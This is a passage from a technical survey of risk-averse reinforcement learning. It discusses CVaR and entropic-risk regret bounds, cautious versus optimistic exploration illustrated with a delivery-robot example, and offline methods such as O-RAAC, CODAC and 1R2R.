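Wang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm for the repeated single choice can guarantee a CVaR regret below the order of √(AK/α), and that their own algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding rate for the mean is √(AK), so at α = 0.05 the CVaR regret is about 4.5 times as large over the same number of rounds. The average CVaR regret per round is of order √(A/(αK)), so reducing it to a given level takes 1/α times as many rounds as for the mean, or 20 times as many at α = 0.05.

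The proof uses two actions that are nearly indistinguishable. Suppose each returns either 1 or 0, and the first fails 5 per cent of the time and the second 4 per cent. At α = 0.05, the first has a CVaR of 0, because its worst 5 per cent of outcomes are all failures. The second has a CVaR of 0.2. Telling the two failure rates apart takes on the order of 0.05/0.01² = 500 trials, whereas detecting a gap of 0.2 between two means takes on the order of 1/0.2² = 25.

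That compares worst cases, and a particular problem can be easier. The robot's choice depends on whether the crash probability is above 0.0087 if it uses CVaR at level 0.1, or above 0.087 if it uses the mean. The true value of 0.05 is about equally far from both thresholds, so the cautious choice is no harder to get right. The estimated CVaR is ten times noisier than the estimated mean, but the gap between the routes is about eleven times wider under CVaR.

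The constants in a regret guarantee can matter more than its rate. With two actions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the leading term of the guarantee for 10,000 rounds is about 23,000. Regret on this scale cannot exceed 10,000, so the guarantee provides no useful limit.

For episodes with many steps and S states, the lower bound becomes √(SAK/α). Wang and colleagues matched it only by assuming that every policy's return has a continuous distribution whose density stays above a positive minimum throughout its range. Without that assumption, their bound was √(SAK)/α, which is 4.5 times larger at α = 0.05. The robot's returns take a few discrete values, so only the weaker guarantee applies.

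*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed the continuity assumption without changing the algorithm. The old proof used continuity to show that the chosen target lay near the true α-quantile, a step Chen's argument avoids. A target of zero always scores zero, so the target the algorithm chooses must have an estimated shortfall of at most α. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no greater than its mean, and is therefore at most α plus an estimation error that shrinks with data.

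The result leaves a term of order (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/α, which matters until K is well above S²A²H⁴/α². For a small task with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, that is 1.6 billion episodes, before constants and logarithms. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the reward for each state and action in advance, including the penalty for a crash it has never had, and has to learn only where its actions lead.

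### The exponential price of entropic risk

For entropic risk, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with |β|H, where β is the risk parameter and H is the episode length. Fei and colleagues proved in 2020 that if an algorithm's regret grows as √T, for T total steps, it must also include a factor of about (e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|. Entropic value is on the same scale as the return, so this factor comes from the heavy weight on rare outcomes rather than from the units. At β = −0.1, a return of −60 counts e⁶, or about 400, times as much in the exponential average as a return of 0. It can therefore decide the ranking of two policies even if it occurs once in 400 episodes, and the agent needs hundreds of episodes to see it.

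The regret bounds for the 2020 algorithms were far above this minimum, with an exponent that grew as the square of the episode length, because the analysis allowed an estimation error to grow by a factor of e^(|β|H) at each of the H steps. A 2021 follow-up by Fei and colleagues instead tracked the errors in the exponential Bellman equation, where each step multiplies them only by the exponential of that step's reward. This change and a bonus that shrinks towards the end of the episode together removed a factor of e^(|β|H²), which is about 22,000 for |β| = 0.1 and H = 10.

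A gap remained in the number of samples needed to find a good policy. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, studied a nested form of entropic risk with discount factor γ and a simulator that the learner can query at any state. They proved that at least e^(|β|/(1−γ)) samples are unavoidable, apart from smaller factors, and gave an algorithm that needs e^(2|β|/(1−γ)). With |β| = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, those are 22,000 and 485 million. (In their convention a positive β is the cautious one.)

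Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, closed the corresponding gap for an agent that learns from ordinary episodes. Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each value, along with a certificate that limits how far the current policy can be from the best. It stops when the certificate is small enough. To get within a small error ε of the best entropic value, it needs on the order of

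SAH × e^(|β|G) / (β²ε²)

episodes when |β|G is large, where G is the highest total reward that one episode can yield. Their lower bound has the same form. Since G may be much smaller than H when rewards are sparse, the bound can be far better than one based on the length of the episode. The same analysis brings the main term of the regret down to an exponent of |β|G/2, in line with the 2020 lower bound, although a smaller term still grows as e^(|β|H).

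According to the full formula, caution multiplies the worst-case number of episodes, compared with the risk-neutral problem, by 1.09 when |β|G is 1, 5.9 when it is 5, 220 when it is 10 and 1.2 million when it is 20. The robot's payoffs span 23 points, so on a single trip β = −0.1 multiplies the number by 1.5, and the β of −0.29 that matches a tolerance of one crash in a thousand multiplies it by 18. If an episode consists of ten trips, β = −0.1 multiplies the worst-case number by 18 million. A string of identical trips is much easier than the worst case, since the robot can apply what it learns on one trip to the others. Even so, anyone choosing β should multiply |β| by the range of possible returns and treat a product above 10 as a warning.

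### Blindness to success

Policy-gradient methods were the most popular approach to CVaR when *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2022. They have no bonus for unfamiliar actions and learn only from what the current policy does, and the blindness to success described in the previous section can stop that learning altogether.

Suppose the robot starts by choosing its route at random and is trained to maximize CVaR at level 0.01. It crashes on 2.5 per cent of trips, so its worst 1 per cent are all crashes. Since these returns all equal the quantile, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. The half of its trips that take the safe route don't enter the calculation. In batches of 400 trips, only about one batch in a hundred has few enough crashes to produce any gradient.

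The paper says there is a tail barrier when the worst fraction w of episodes all have the same return and w is larger than α. It proves that the chance of escaping within n updates, with N episodes in each, is at most n × exp(−2N(w − α)²). With α = 0.05, w = 0.25 and N = 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches reduce it further because they estimate the uninformative tail more accurately.

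In the paper's maze, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The short path passes a post where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard imposes a penalty that averages 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and is best for CVaR at level 0.05, the average return of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. For most of the standard method's training, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in the worst episodes, which all returned −32, so the gradient was zero.

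Starting with mild risk aversion and tightening it gradually, as the previous section described, exposed the agent to the long path, but on its own this schedule still left the agent settling on the short one. The agent also needed a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns and generates them more often, here by making the guard more frequent and the toll higher. The update then weights each episode to correct for the altered odds. With the sampler alone, the agent still overlooked the long path, and it learned to take that path only when the sampler and the schedule were combined.

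The combined method, CeSoR, also did well at α = 0.01 on a simulated driving task in which the agent follows an erratic car. The car brakes hard with a probability of only 0.002 at each of its decisions. CeSoR kept a longer distance from it and reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse than a risk-neutral one, even when judged by CVaR. This failure complicates comparisons between objectives, because a cautious agent's poor result may be due to its training rather than its objective.

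CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions. A simulator provides this, and a company that collects driving data can choose the hours and roads. The owner of a robot on a real street cannot set the conditions to produce more crashes, and would not want to.

### Optimism in a constrained actor-critic

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in agents that maximise reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost (the average of the highest costs) below a limit. It starts from WCSAC, an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside critics, networks that predict the policy's future reward and cost. In a version of the guarded maze, agents trained with WCSAC sometimes took neither path and never reached the goal.

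ORAC trains several critics from different starting weights and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. At each step it nudges the policy's proposed action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost. Cost gets more weight when its optimistic estimate is above the limit and less when it is below. The nudges affect only data collection and fade to nothing during training.

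In their maze, the long path always costs 4, and the short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there. The limit is 5. If the guard is there with probability 0.15, the short path's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit, but its CVaR at level 0.05 is far above it. At that probability, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. At a guard probability of 0.1, ORAC found it in eight runs and WCSAC in three. Ten runs per setting are few, but ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs overall and WCSAC in 9, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Both methods had some help from a bonus point in a corner of the maze, which drew them towards the long path.

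The gains on larger tasks are much smaller. In PointGoal1, where a simulated robot steers around obstacles under a cost limit of 10, ORAC scored 34.2 and WCSAC 33.8 at level 0.5, and both stayed within the limit. In the harder PointButton1, ORAC's CVaR cost at the same level was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9, but at level 0.25 both exceeded the limit, ORAC by slightly more. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs. In CityLearn, which simulates a building's energy use with occasional power cuts, ORAC and WCSAC scored about −1,300 and −1,418, with nearly equal CVaR costs. Optimism clearly helps when caution stops an agent from finding any good policy, but the evidence that it helps elsewhere is weak.

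### Low regret and safe exploration

Wang and colleagues write that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration", which is partly right. Under the mean, a robot built up regret by staying on the safe route. Under CVaR at level 0.1, a safe trip adds no regret and each risky trip adds 9.5, so a robot with low regret cannot have made many risky trips.

An algorithm can still make many bad choices in total. Suppose the robot runs the single-choice algorithm of Wang and colleagues for 10,000 trips, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the observed crash rate stays close to 0.05, the bonuses lead the robot to take the risky route about 1,100 times, and it crashes about 55 times. The algorithm is working as designed, and its worst-case performance is close to the best possible.

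Regret also doesn't depend on what happens on a trip. It compares the CVaR of the chosen policy with that of the best one, so a first risky trip adds 9.5 whether or not the robot crashes. A robot can even crash regularly with no regret. If the crash probability were 0.008, the risky route would have a CVaR of 1.16 and would be the right choice, so a perfect robot would take it every time and crash, on average, eight times in 1,000 trips.

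The bounds assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, so one episode adds at most 1 to the regret, however bad it is. With two actions, α = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, √(AK/α) is 632. A bound of that size allows hundreds of episodes under the worst available policy, so it does not protect an operator who cannot tolerate even one.

Others who work on optimistic exploration make more modest claims. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. Keramati and colleagues treat fast learning and safe exploration as different problems, and recommend their method where bad outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic". They did find that faster learning reduced total harm. For three simulated diabetes patients, the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar was 11.2, 2.3 and 3.3 per cent with ε-greedy exploration, and 4.2, 1.4 and 1.7 per cent with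 their method. That reduction is welcome in a simulator, but at 4.2 per cent a real patient would still have about one dangerous episode in every 24.

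## Making the agent cautious about what it does not know

An optimistic agent treats ignorance as a reason to try something. An operator who worries about crashes during training may instead want an agent that holds back until it knows more. A risk-averse objective does not produce such an agent by itself. CVaR and entropic risk account for chance, but the agent has to compute them from an estimate of the odds. If that estimate leaves out crashes, the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid them.

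### Ten clean trips

Suppose the robot maximises CVaR at level 0.1 and has made ten risky trips without a crash, which happens with probability 0.60. It estimates the crash probability as 0 and therefore the risky route's CVaR as 3. The safe route's CVaR is 1, so the robot takes the risky route, whose true CVaR is −8.5. A stricter risk level would not help, because all ten returns the robot has observed are 3.

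If the robot starts with a uniform prior on the crash probability, then after n trips without a crash, the probability that the crash rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^(n+1). For n = 10 this equals 0.05 at p = 0.24, so the robot's 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate is nearly one trip in four. At that rate the risky route has a mean return of about −2.5, and a robot that judges routes by this bound stays on the safe one.

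The prior alone would not have stopped a robot that maximises mean return from taking the risky route. After ten clean trips, the crash probability averaged over the posterior is 1/12, which gives that route a mean return of 1.08, slightly more than the alternative.

### The price of holding back

After 32 clean trips on the risky route, the upper bound falls below 0.087 and the route starts to look better than the safe one. The cautious robot will not make those trips, because before the first one the bound is 0.95 and the route looks worth −18.9, and no number of trips on the safe route changes that. The ten clean trips in the example must have come from another source, such as a log of earlier deliveries or a supervisor. If the robot were forced to make 32 risky trips, it would complete them without a crash only 19 per cent of the time. After one crash, it would need 51 clean trips instead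 of 32.

Denrell and March described a related trap in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. An agent that repeats what went well and drops what went badly corrects its overestimates, because it keeps taking the actions that early luck made look too good. It doesn't correct its underestimates, because it stops taking an action once early bad luck makes it look too bad.

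The greedy robot, which abandons the risky route after an early crash, has this problem even though it is not averse to risk. Averaged over many such robots, the estimate of the route's value is too low, even though each trip was a fair sample. The problem is worse for the cautious robot, because its prior makes it avoid the route even before a crash.

### Ways to represent ignorance

The uniform prior is a simple example of the Bayesian models that posterior sampling uses. These models work well when the agent can count outcomes. With neural networks, researchers more often train an ensemble and treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of ignorance, as ORAC does. A third option is a credal set, which contains the probability distributions that the data do not rule out, without assigning probabilities to them. One way to build it is to keep every crash probability that makes the data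 at least, say, 15 per cent as likely as the best-fitting one does. After ten trips without a crash, that set runs from 0 to 0.17.

The agent then needs a rule for choosing actions under this uncertainty. It can evaluate each action under a pessimistic member of the set, as the robot did with its 95 per cent bound. Or it can apply one risk measure to models and outcomes together, as Rigter and colleagues did with CVaR in 2021, so that a crash counts equally whether it comes from bad luck or from a bad environment. For the robot, CVaR computed with the averaged crash probability of 1/12 is −16.2.

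| How the robot judges the risky route | Crash probability used after ten clean trips | Score | Choice | Clean trips needed to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, CVaR at 0.1 | 0 | 3 | risky | 1 |
| Posterior average, mean | 0.083 | 1.08 | risky | 10 |
| Credal set, worst mean | 0.17 | −1.0 | safe | 21 |
| 95% bound, mean | 0.24 | −2.5 | safe | 32 |
| Posterior average, CVaR at 0.1 | 0.083 | −16.2 | safe | 114 |
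| 95% bound, CVaR at 0.1 | 0.24 | −20 | safe | 343 |

The last row combines caution about the odds with caution about the outcome. Anyone who uses both should calculate before training how many clean trips the agent will need, because 343 may be more than it will ever get.

### Caution that wears off

If fixed caution keeps the agent from learning, one remedy is to start cautious and grow bolder. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, do this with a single adjustable number. Their agent knows the rewards and keeps a posterior over the transition probabilities of each state and action. It plans with

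V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × (q-quantile of E[V(s′)]) },

where γ is the discount factor and the quantile runs over the plausible models. With q = 0.05 and a single decision, this is the robot's 95 per cent bound. A q below 0.5 penalises unfamiliar actions, and a q above 0.5 gives them a bonus.

Once the agent has tried an action a large number of times, n, the penalty or bonus is about z × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of what follows the action and z is the q-quantile of a standard normal distribution. For the risky route at q = 0.05, this is −0.82 after 100 trips and −0.08 after 10,000. The caution disappears as data arrive, leaving the ordinary mean, so with enough data the robot takes the risky route and crashes on one trip in twenty. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and distinguish their problem from safe exploration, where the danger lies in the environment itself.

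In tasks with several steps, a guarantee needs a more extreme quantile than one might expect. To be 90 per cent sure that a policy's true value is at least the computed value in all ten states of a task, the agent must plan with q of about 0.01.

Song and colleagues also prove that a fixed low q can fail when the agent could learn which environment it is in by giving up almost no reward. In their example, a safe action gives a small reward at every step. A second action gives no reward for one step but reveals which of two environments the agent is in. A third action leads to a reward of 1 forever in the good environment and to no reward in the bad one. After taking the second action, the agent can always return to the safe one. An agent that is 90 per cent sure it is in the good environment and plans with q = 0.05 never takes the second action.

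The fault arises because the agent evaluates every future step with its current posterior, so its plan gives no value to an observation that would resolve its uncertainty. If the small reward is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the environment is good, regret grows by 3.1 at every step, forever. This has been called a self-confirming trap. An agent could avoid it by including its own beliefs in the state and planning for how they will change, as Rigter and colleagues' agent does, but that requires much more computation.

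Their own solution keeps the simple planner and changes q. The agent divides its experience into pseudo-episodes of random length, about 1/(1 − γ) steps each. At the start of the k-th one it updates its posterior, sets

q = max{ 1 − κ × (visits to this action / average visits) × ln(2k)/√k, floor }

for each state and action, and plans again. (The symbol κ stands for a strength parameter that they write as δ.) The factor ln(2k)/√k eventually shrinks, so q rises, and it rises first for the actions that the agent has tried least.

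With κ = 10, a floor of 0.2, and each delivery counted as one pseudo-episode, a robot with a uniform prior and no data makes 116 safe trips. On the 117th, its q for the risky route has reached 0.91, and it tries that route. If nothing goes wrong, it makes six risky trips in a row, then returns to the safe route because its higher visit count has lowered q. The chance of a crash in those six trips is 26 per cent. Waiting did not make them safer, since the robot learned nothing about the risky route while it waited. In a larger task the delay can be more useful, because the agent may learn helpful things nearby.

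Song and colleagues prove that regret, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, grows as √T for T steps, up to logarithmic factors. This holds both against the best policy for the true environment and against the best cautious policy under the current posterior. The first bound includes a term proportional to κ for the regret caused by early caution. The proof relies on the agent's estimates being optimistic with probability at least 1 − κSA ln(2k)/√k. With κ = 10, 16 states and 4 actions, as in one of their experiments, this lower bound is negative for the first 150 million pseudo-episodes. The experiment had about 900, so its results must be judged without support from the proof.

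They compared the adaptive agent with posterior sampling and with agents that kept q at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, over 100 runs of 4,500 steps. RiverSwim is a chain of 6 or 10 states with a small reward at the start and a large one at the far end. On the short chain, the agent with q = 0.1 stayed near the start. On the long chain, all three fixed agents stayed there. Even the agent with q = 0.5, which was not pessimistic, did so, which means the agent needed some optimism on that chain. The adaptive agent reached the far end sooner than posterior sampling and had lower regret.

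The second task was a slippery four-by-four grid with a shortcut that dropped the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9. Posterior sampling did worst, because it sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked good. Among the fixed agents, q = 0.3 generally beat 0.5, but 0.1 could be worse than 0.3. The adaptive agent again had lower regret than posterior sampling. An agent in a hole escapes with probability 0.2 per step, so a fall delays it by five steps on average. The experiment shows that early caution can be worthwhile when mistakes waste time, but it does not test mistakes that end the run.

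### Planning against every plausible model

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) tested credal sets on a driving task that resembles the choice between the two routes. A car crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 40 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes three hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1. Its mean reward is 20.4, and the car crashes 27 per cent of the time. The detour takes 26 steps and always earns 14 points.

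In this test, the agent plans without exploring, from a fixed data set with 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of every hazard cell. Löhr and colleagues compared three planners over 150 data sets and drove each planned route 1,000 times. The first maximised the mean under point estimates and crashed on an average of 27 per cent of drives. The second maximised CVaR at level 0.1 under the same estimates. It drove into the hazards as long as the data contained no crash there, the same mistake the robot made after ten clean trips. The third maximised the worst CVaR over the credal sets and never crashed, however few observations it had.

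The same paper reports a similar failure in a simulated hospital. A network trained on CVaR stopped sending home patients with sepsis if its data included even a few cases with an unusual presentation. Without such cases, it did no better than an ordinary network.

The driving task favors caution, however, because the detour is the better route under CVaR, so an agent that always refuses the shortcut is always right. By the paper's own formulas, the credal planner would refuse a perfectly safe shortcut even after 50 clean observations of each hazard cell. The upper bound would be 0.037 for one cell and 0.11 for three, so the worst tenth of drives in the planner's calculation would still all be crashes.

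The planner also needs to know a safe route well, because pessimism gives little guidance to an agent that is uncertain about everything. With 1,000 observations per cell, the detour's crash probability could be as high as 0.046. With only 100, the bound would rise to 0.38, and the detour would look dangerous too.

### Caution in driving and walking robots

Learning is easier when the dangerous action has a mild version. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) uses this to teach a one-tenth-scale rally car to drive fast off-road. The car starts with a low speed limit. An ensemble of networks predicts the distribution of returns, and the algorithm raises the limit only while doing so improves the CVaR of the ensemble's pooled prediction.

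Pooling the networks' predictions makes the car sensitive to disagreement among them. Suppose four of five networks predict no crash on the robot's risky route and the fifth predicts one with probability 0.5. Their separate CVaRs at level 0.1 average −1.6. The pooled crash probability is 0.1, so the pooled CVaR is −20, and the fifth network's prediction is enough to stop the robot. Stachowicz and Levine examined a simulated rollover that only one network in the ensemble had predicted. The algorithm also trains the networks to give spread-out predictions for speeds above the current limit, so that they do not become confident about actions the car has never taken.

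On the real car, their method had two failures during training, neither above 2 metres per second. A standard method had four, two of them above that speed. The cautious car also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. These are tiny counts, and the paper gives no spread for them. The simulations are better evidence, with five seeds and 250,000 steps each:

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
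|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without the estimate of ignorance | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

With the other parts of RACER in place, adding the estimate of ignorance prevented about 40 per cent of the remaining rollovers. Those other parts accounted for most of the improvement over the standard method. The full method still rolled the car over 69 times. RACER escapes the trap of the cautious robot because the car can learn something about driving at 2.1 metres per second by driving at 2. The delivery robot has no slow version of its risky route, and Stachowicz and Levine say that their method needs some region of safe actions to start from.

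Both the credal planner and RACER are cautious about their predictions of what will happen. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies caution to the policy itself. Before each update, the algorithm finds a nearby policy that does worse than the current one, computes the change that would improve that worse policy, and applies that change to the current policy. The paper shows that, under some approximations, the nearby policy is the most likely one in the lower tail of what the agent's limited data allow.

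This gives rare bad actions more weight than rare good ones. In a simplified case with illustrative settings, an action three standard deviations from the policy's usual choice gets about 30 per cent more weight in the update if it turned out badly, and about 24 per cent less if it turned out well. This deliberate hot stove effect should make the agent safer, but also slower to follow up lucky discoveries.

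Mani and colleagues added the method to four existing algorithms for learning under a cost limit. They tested it on two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, and on two simulated walking robots, with five seeds each. The navigation agents trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 10 per episode. In every comparison, the addition improved safety, return or both. On PointGoal1, it lowered the cost of the algorithm that was already the safest without reducing its return. On the walking robots, where the cost counts falls, it also reduced the number of episodes with a fall. When they applied a similar change only to the network that predicts returns, the agents became no safer, and the cost sometimes rose. Five seeds are few, and the comparison somewhat favours the new method because they tuned its two new settings but left the original algorithms'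 settings unchanged.

Their experiments also bear on whether caution should fade as data accumulate. If the size of the disturbance stays fixed, the implied pessimism grows. At their illustrative setting, the nearby policy is at the 16th percentile after 100 independent samples and below the 0.1th after 1,000. They also tried holding the percentile fixed, which shrinks the disturbance. Both versions beat the original algorithm, so these results give no strong reason to prefer either.

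### When the estimate of ignorance is wrong

All of these methods depend on the agent estimating its own uncertainty roughly correctly. An overconfident prior removes the protection from the start. If the robot's prior is equivalent to having seen 98 clean trips, its 95 per cent bound starts at 0.03, and it takes the risky route on its first trip.

Ensembles can be overconfident in a less obvious way. If five networks train on ten trips without a crash, each with a return of 3, all five can learn to predict 3. Giving each network a different random sample of the data does not help, because the returns in every sample are identical. Any disagreement must come from the networks' starting weights, which contain no information about crashes.

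Löhr and colleagues found such overconfidence in tests on medical images. As they increasingly corrupted pictures of blood cells, the networks' accuracy fell sharply, but the credal sets from existing methods barely widened. They then measured how often a network was less certain about an image of something else than about a blood cell. Guessing would score 0.5. On breast scans, four ensemble methods scored below 0.05, meaning they were nearly always more certain about the scans than about the blood cells. A method that checks how many similar training images exist scored 0.98. These networks are classifiers, not exploring agents, but an agent that measures its ignorance with the same kind of ensemble could enter a new region with full confidence.

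Miscounting the data also causes errors. Successive steps of an episode resemble each other, so a thousand of them may carry only as much information as fifty independent ones. An agent that makes ten trips without incident on the same dry afternoon learns little about the risky route in the rain. Mani and colleagues could not estimate the effective number of independent steps, so they tuned the strength of their method by hand.

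If an agent underestimates its ignorance, the training logs show failures in places where it reported low uncertainty, often soon after it reached a new region or a higher speed. Overestimated ignorance is easier to miss because the cost curve looks excellent. The reward stays at the level of the safe option, as it did for the fixed agents in RiverSwim, and the visit counts of some actions stop growing while their uncertainty stays high. If uncertainty stays high as the visit counts grow, the agent is probably mistaking chance for ignorance.

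An operator can check for overconfidence by recording the agent's 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate each time it tries something new, then comparing that bound with the crash rate that followed. If the later rate exceeds the bound much more than one time in twenty, the agent's uncertainty estimates are too small, and it will not be cautious enough where it has the least data.

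## Learning from batches of data

Many agents learn from batches, which are sets of episodes collected before the policy next changes. Sometimes the agent only ever gets one batch, such as a hospital's old treatment records. In other cases, an operator collects several batches and changes the policy only between them. An operator who already has a working policy may also limit exploration so that the agent's total reward stays close to what that policy would have earned.

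### One fixed batch

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed batch of data. Training harms nobody because the agent takes no actions. But the agent has no chance to discover its mistakes before deployment, when they can cause harm.

An offline agent's most common mistake is to overvalue actions that are missing from the data. Suppose a city has 20 untested roads, each truly worth 1, and a network predicts their values with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 predictions averages 2.87, and an agent that trusts the predictions will pick that road. An exploring agent would drive there, receive 1 and lower its estimate, but an offline agent never gets this correction. In longer tasks the errors also accumulate, because the agent computes the value of each action from the best-looking action in the next state. With a discount factor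 of 0.9, an overestimate of 1.87 at every step adds up to 18.7.

Real errors can be far larger. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared the predicted and actual returns of agents trained on data from a simulated walking robot. On one data set, an earlier method predicted a return of about 770,000, but the actual return in simulation was 118.

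The standard remedy is pessimism, which subtracts the bonus that an optimistic agent would add. With the same constant as before, 23, the agent scores each route by its average minus 23/√n. If the log contains 1,000 safe trips and ten risky trips without a crash, the safe route scores 0.27 and the risky one −4.3. The agent would prefer the risky route only if the log contained at least 72 risky trips without a crash. Pessimism kept the cautious robot in the previous section from collecting more data, but an offline agent collects none anyway, so the case for pessimism is much stronger offline.

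How well learning from a batch of data works depends on coverage. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain it. Suppose the robot took the risky route on 1 per cent of logged trips. If the objective is the mean, the best policy always takes that route and C* is 100. If the objective is CVaR at level 0.1, the best policy takes the safe route and C* is 1.01. The error bound grows as √(C*S/K) for S states and K episodes, so with records from such a cautious operator, learning the risky policy takes about a hundred times as much data as learning the safe one for the same guarantee.

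The same paper covers a whole family of risk measures, including CVaR and entropic risk, in both nested and static forms. The algorithm estimates rewards and transitions from counts, works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as 1/√n. In the nested version an action absent from the data gets a value of zero, the lowest possible. For nested CVaR over H steps the error is at most of the order of

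(sum over steps h of 1 + 2(H − h)/α) × √(C*S/K).

With H = 10, the sum is 100 for the mean and 910 for CVaR at level 0.1, so the CVaR guarantee requires about 83 times as many episodes. It is unclear whether that many are necessary. The paper also proves a lower bound for the whole family, but for CVaR that bound is zero unless α is close to 1, because the hard example used in the proof depends on a rare good outcome, which CVaR ignores. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies the nested entropic case with discounting.

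### Caution with neural networks

O-RAAC, the first fully offline risk-averse method, keeps its actions close to those in the data. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) train one network to imitate the logged actions and a second to adjust its output slightly. A third network learns the distribution of returns, and the second is trained to raise the CVaR of that distribution.

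"Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning" tested O-RAAC on logs from simulated robots, with rare penalties added. A running robot, for example, lost 70 points with probability 0.1 at every step above a speed limit. On one log, O-RAAC reached a CVaR of 214 at level 0.1, compared with 66 for a similar method that maximised the mean and 9 for the policy that had produced the log. Their mean returns were 331, 341 and 344 respectively, so O-RAAC's mean was only slightly lower. Without the imitation component, its CVaR fell to −55.

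Imitating the data is a disadvantage when the policy that collected them ignored risk. Ma and colleagues trained agents on the full training history of such a policy, in a task where the direct path to a goal crosses a region with occasional heavy penalties. Over 100 test episodes, O-RAAC spent 139 time steps in that region, compared with 94 for the agent that had collected the data. Their own method, CODAC, spent none, although the data contained no examples of such caution to copy. In a harder version with a four-legged robot, CODAC still spent 348 steps there, compared with 1,196 for O-RAAC.

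CODAC lowers the predicted returns of actions that the learning policy favours but the data rarely contain. The penalty is proportional to (μ − b)/b, where μ is the probability that the learning policy gives the action and b is the action's frequency in the data. If the risky route makes up 1 per cent of trips in the data and the learning policy takes each of the two routes half the time, the risky route gets a penalty of 49 units and the safe route gets a bonus of 0.49. With a strong enough penalty, the predicted distribution provably lies below the true one at every quantile, so its CVaR is below the true CVaR at every level. The proof assumes that every action appears in the data for every state and that returns have a continuous distribution. The delivery robot's returns do not meet the second assumption.

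The penalty also shifts the whole distribution down by the same amount. If the log contains no crash, the agent predicts a guaranteed return somewhat below 3, with no chance of a much lower one. It avoids the risky route only if the penalty is large enough, and that depends on how rare the action is in the log, regardless of how much damage it could do.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses risk aversion itself as the source of pessimism. Its algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models on the logged data and trains the policy on imagined episodes. At each step it draws several possible next states from the ensemble and continues from one of the bad ones. A step can look bad because the environment is random there or because the models disagree, so the agent learns to avoid both.

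Under simplifying assumptions, the two sources of uncertainty combine as √(σ_A² + σ_E²), where σ_A is the spread due to chance and σ_E is the spread due to ignorance. CVaR at level 0.1 subtracts 1.755 times this combined spread from the expected return. A σ_E of 1 adds 1.8 points to the penalty when σ_A is 0, but raises it only from 8.8 to 8.9 when σ_A is 5, as on the risky route. The agent is therefore least sensitive to gaps in its data where outcomes are noisiest.

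In a currency-trading task, 1R2R reached a CVaR of 64, compared with 31 when the algorithm drew next states without favouring the bad ones, but its average return was 79 instead of 100. With a single model in place of the ensemble, the CVaR was still 61, so almost all of the benefit came from caution about randomness. Tasks with walking robots and no randomness gave better evidence for caution about what the model doesn't know, since training broke down without it on several data sets. 1R2R did badly on some logs that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, scoring 11 in one such task, where a method that ignored risk and stayed close to the log scored 60.

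1R2R uses a nested measure, while O-RAAC and CODAC use the faulty shortcut described earlier, applying CVaR to the remaining return at each step. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, optimise the risk of the whole episode from a fixed log. They add the return so far to the state, then alternate between using the predicted distribution of episode returns to weight each possible return and improving the policy under those weights while keeping it near the data. In a trading task, one of their agents matched CODAC's CVaR at level 0.2 and had a higher mean. When the data came from a random policy, both of their agents did better than CODAC and O-RAAC. The method relies heavily on the predicted distribution, which they acknowledge is less accurate offline.

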